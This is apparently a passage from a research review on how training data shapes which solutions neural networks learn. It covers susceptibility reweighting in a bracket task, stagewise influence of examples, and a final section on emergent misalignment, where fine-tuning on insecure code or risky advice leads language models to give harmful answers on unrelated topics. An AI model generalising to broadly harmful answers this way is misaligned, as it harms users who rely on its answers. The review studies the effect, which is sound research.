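The training set leaves out strings on which the rules give different answers, such as "))((". These strings later serve as the test. A network that follows Nested scores near 1 on them, and one that follows Equal-Count scores near 0.

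To choose the intervention, Wang and Murfet measured each example's **susceptibility**, which is how much the estimated λ of a solution changes when that example gets slightly more weight. To favour Nested, one should add weight in proportion to

susceptibility at Equal-Count − susceptibility at Nested

and to favour Equal-Count, the reverse. This simple form is exact, to first order, only if the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equally large overall, so they used it as a starting point.

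Measurements on 30 networks identified two kinds of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind and, counting from the left, closing brackets are ahead at more positions than opening brackets are, as in "))((((". Both rules reject both kinds. Wang and Murfet generated more of each, then trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset.

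| Training data | Intended effect | Measured change in λ̂ | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | make Nested more complex | rises for Nested, hardly changes for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | make Equal-Count more complex | falls for both, most for Nested | 0.497 |

All 100 networks trained with extra "almost nested" strings learned Equal-Count. Steering towards Nested was only partly successful, and it worked because the added strings made Nested simpler, not because they made Equal-Count more complex, as the researchers had planned. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes tiny changes to the data, becomes inaccurate for changes of this size. The strings may also be easy for Nested because a string that begins with a closing bracket is wrong from its first character.

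In theory, reweighting the examples does not change λ for a solution that fits every example perfectly. It only multiplies excess losses that are never negative by positive constants, and λ does not depend on how steeply the loss rises. The measured differences would then reflect the volume of good weights at the tolerance the sampler uses. This volume still affects the posterior at finite n, so the intervention makes sense, but the leading-order formula no longer explains its effect.

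The proportions of networks that learned each rule also differ from those a posterior would give. At equal loss, the posterior odds in favour of the simpler solution are n^Δλ, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the complexity gap. With 10,000 examples, a gap of 1 would give odds of 10,000 to 1. Yet networks trained on the original data split between the rules, depending on their starting weights and the order of the data. Changing the data shifted the split in the predicted direction. Wang and Murfet count this as evidence that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior, though the added strings also change the gradients and could change how fast a network learns each rule.

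They used the same method on a language model with 3 million parameters, reweighting word pieces by how strongly they engaged the induction heads, the attention heads that continue a phrase by copying from its earlier occurrence. Giving the relevant word pieces zero weight almost entirely prevented these heads from forming, and multiplying their weight by two or four made the heads form sooner. Most theories of learning would predict this, since the intervention removes or strengthens the pattern the heads exploit. The bracket experiment is the more distinctive test because both rules already gave the right answer on every added string.

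### When the same example helps and then harms

How much an example matters can also change during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* measures one example's influence on another as the rate at which the posterior average of the second example's loss changes as the first gets more weight. This equals minus the covariance of their losses over the posterior. If parameters that give a low loss on one example also tend to give a low loss on the other, giving either example more weight lowers the average loss on both.

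Near a Bayesian transition, where two solutions hold shares p and 1 − p of the posterior, the covariance gains a term:

p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

Each difference is between the two solutions' average losses on an example. If the differences for two examples are 2 nats and 1 nat, the term is 0.5 when the solutions' shares are equal but 0.02 when the shares are 99% and 1%. Influence should therefore peak at the transition, most strongly for examples on which the solutions' losses differ. If the new solution lowers the loss on one example and raises it on the other, the term has the opposite sign and can turn a helpful example into a harmful one.

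The researchers tested these predictions on a two-layer linear network that learned the features of animals and plants. It separated animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and finally individual species. Early on, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows because both are animals, but it hindered this learning once the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern. Removing an example for only a short period had the largest effect when the example's estimated influence was at its peak.

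In the Pythia language models, repeated phrases began to influence one another more strongly after about 128 training steps, and this influence peaked at around step 30,000. Opening and closing delimiters, such as brackets, helped each other very early in training but later interfered with each other. Timing also mattered in a separate experiment on a small language model, where giving repeated phrases more weight just as the induction heads began to form sped up their formation more than doing so earlier.

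These findings are good evidence that the effect of data depends on when the network sees it, but they are also consistent with explanations other than the Bayesian one. In the linear network, the researchers could also derive the data's changing influence from the strengths of the modes learned so far, which follow from gradient descent alone. Their sampler also stays near the current weights, so it may never reach the other solution that is supposed to cause the peak. For a fixed set of independent examples, the posterior does not depend on the order in which they arrive, so a Bayesian learner that eventually sees all the data would have no critical period.

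### Narrow fine-tuning and broad misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called **emergent misalignment**. In later experiments, fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice produced the same effect.

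A model trained only on risky financial advice can fit the data with a narrow solution, which gives bad advice only about money, or a general one, which gives harmful answers on many subjects. The training examples don't distinguish between the two. If the general solution is simpler, the Bayesian account predicts that the model will learn it.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, based on measures of efficiency and stability. This agrees with the prediction, but neither measure is λ, so they don't provide the complexity gap needed for the log-odds.

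Zhang and colleagues searched for a narrower solution. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that had lower training loss than another but behaved better on other subjects. The apparent differences shrank as they evaluated more answers, and they found no meaningful example. The runs may all have reached the same solution, or different ones that are all broadly misaligned. The search covered only one model and one dataset.

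Forgetting may account for part of the effect. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. A general harmful solution does not explain why good answers would have this effect. Forgetting might, because further training of any kind could erase some of the model's earlier safety training.

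Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the misalignment is general. They used the original model's internal representations to measure how far 822 test prompts were from the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to the data, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation.

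The form of the data also mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced misalignment by about half on average. Li and colleagues compared the directions in a model's internal activity that separate harmful from harmless answers. In one model, medical and financial advice produced similar directions (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but medical advice and insecure code produced unrelated ones (−0.04). Different datasets therefore seem to lead to different solutions, each of which generalizes to prompts like those in its dataset, so a comparison between one narrow and one general solution is too coarse to describe them.

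The measurements are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a small number of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that most of the effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. Such a fast reversal would fit the calculation above, in which about a hundred distinguishing examples can reverse the odds. With lengths matched, the researchers could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that existing explanations are hard to test against one another because they rely on different models and training setups.
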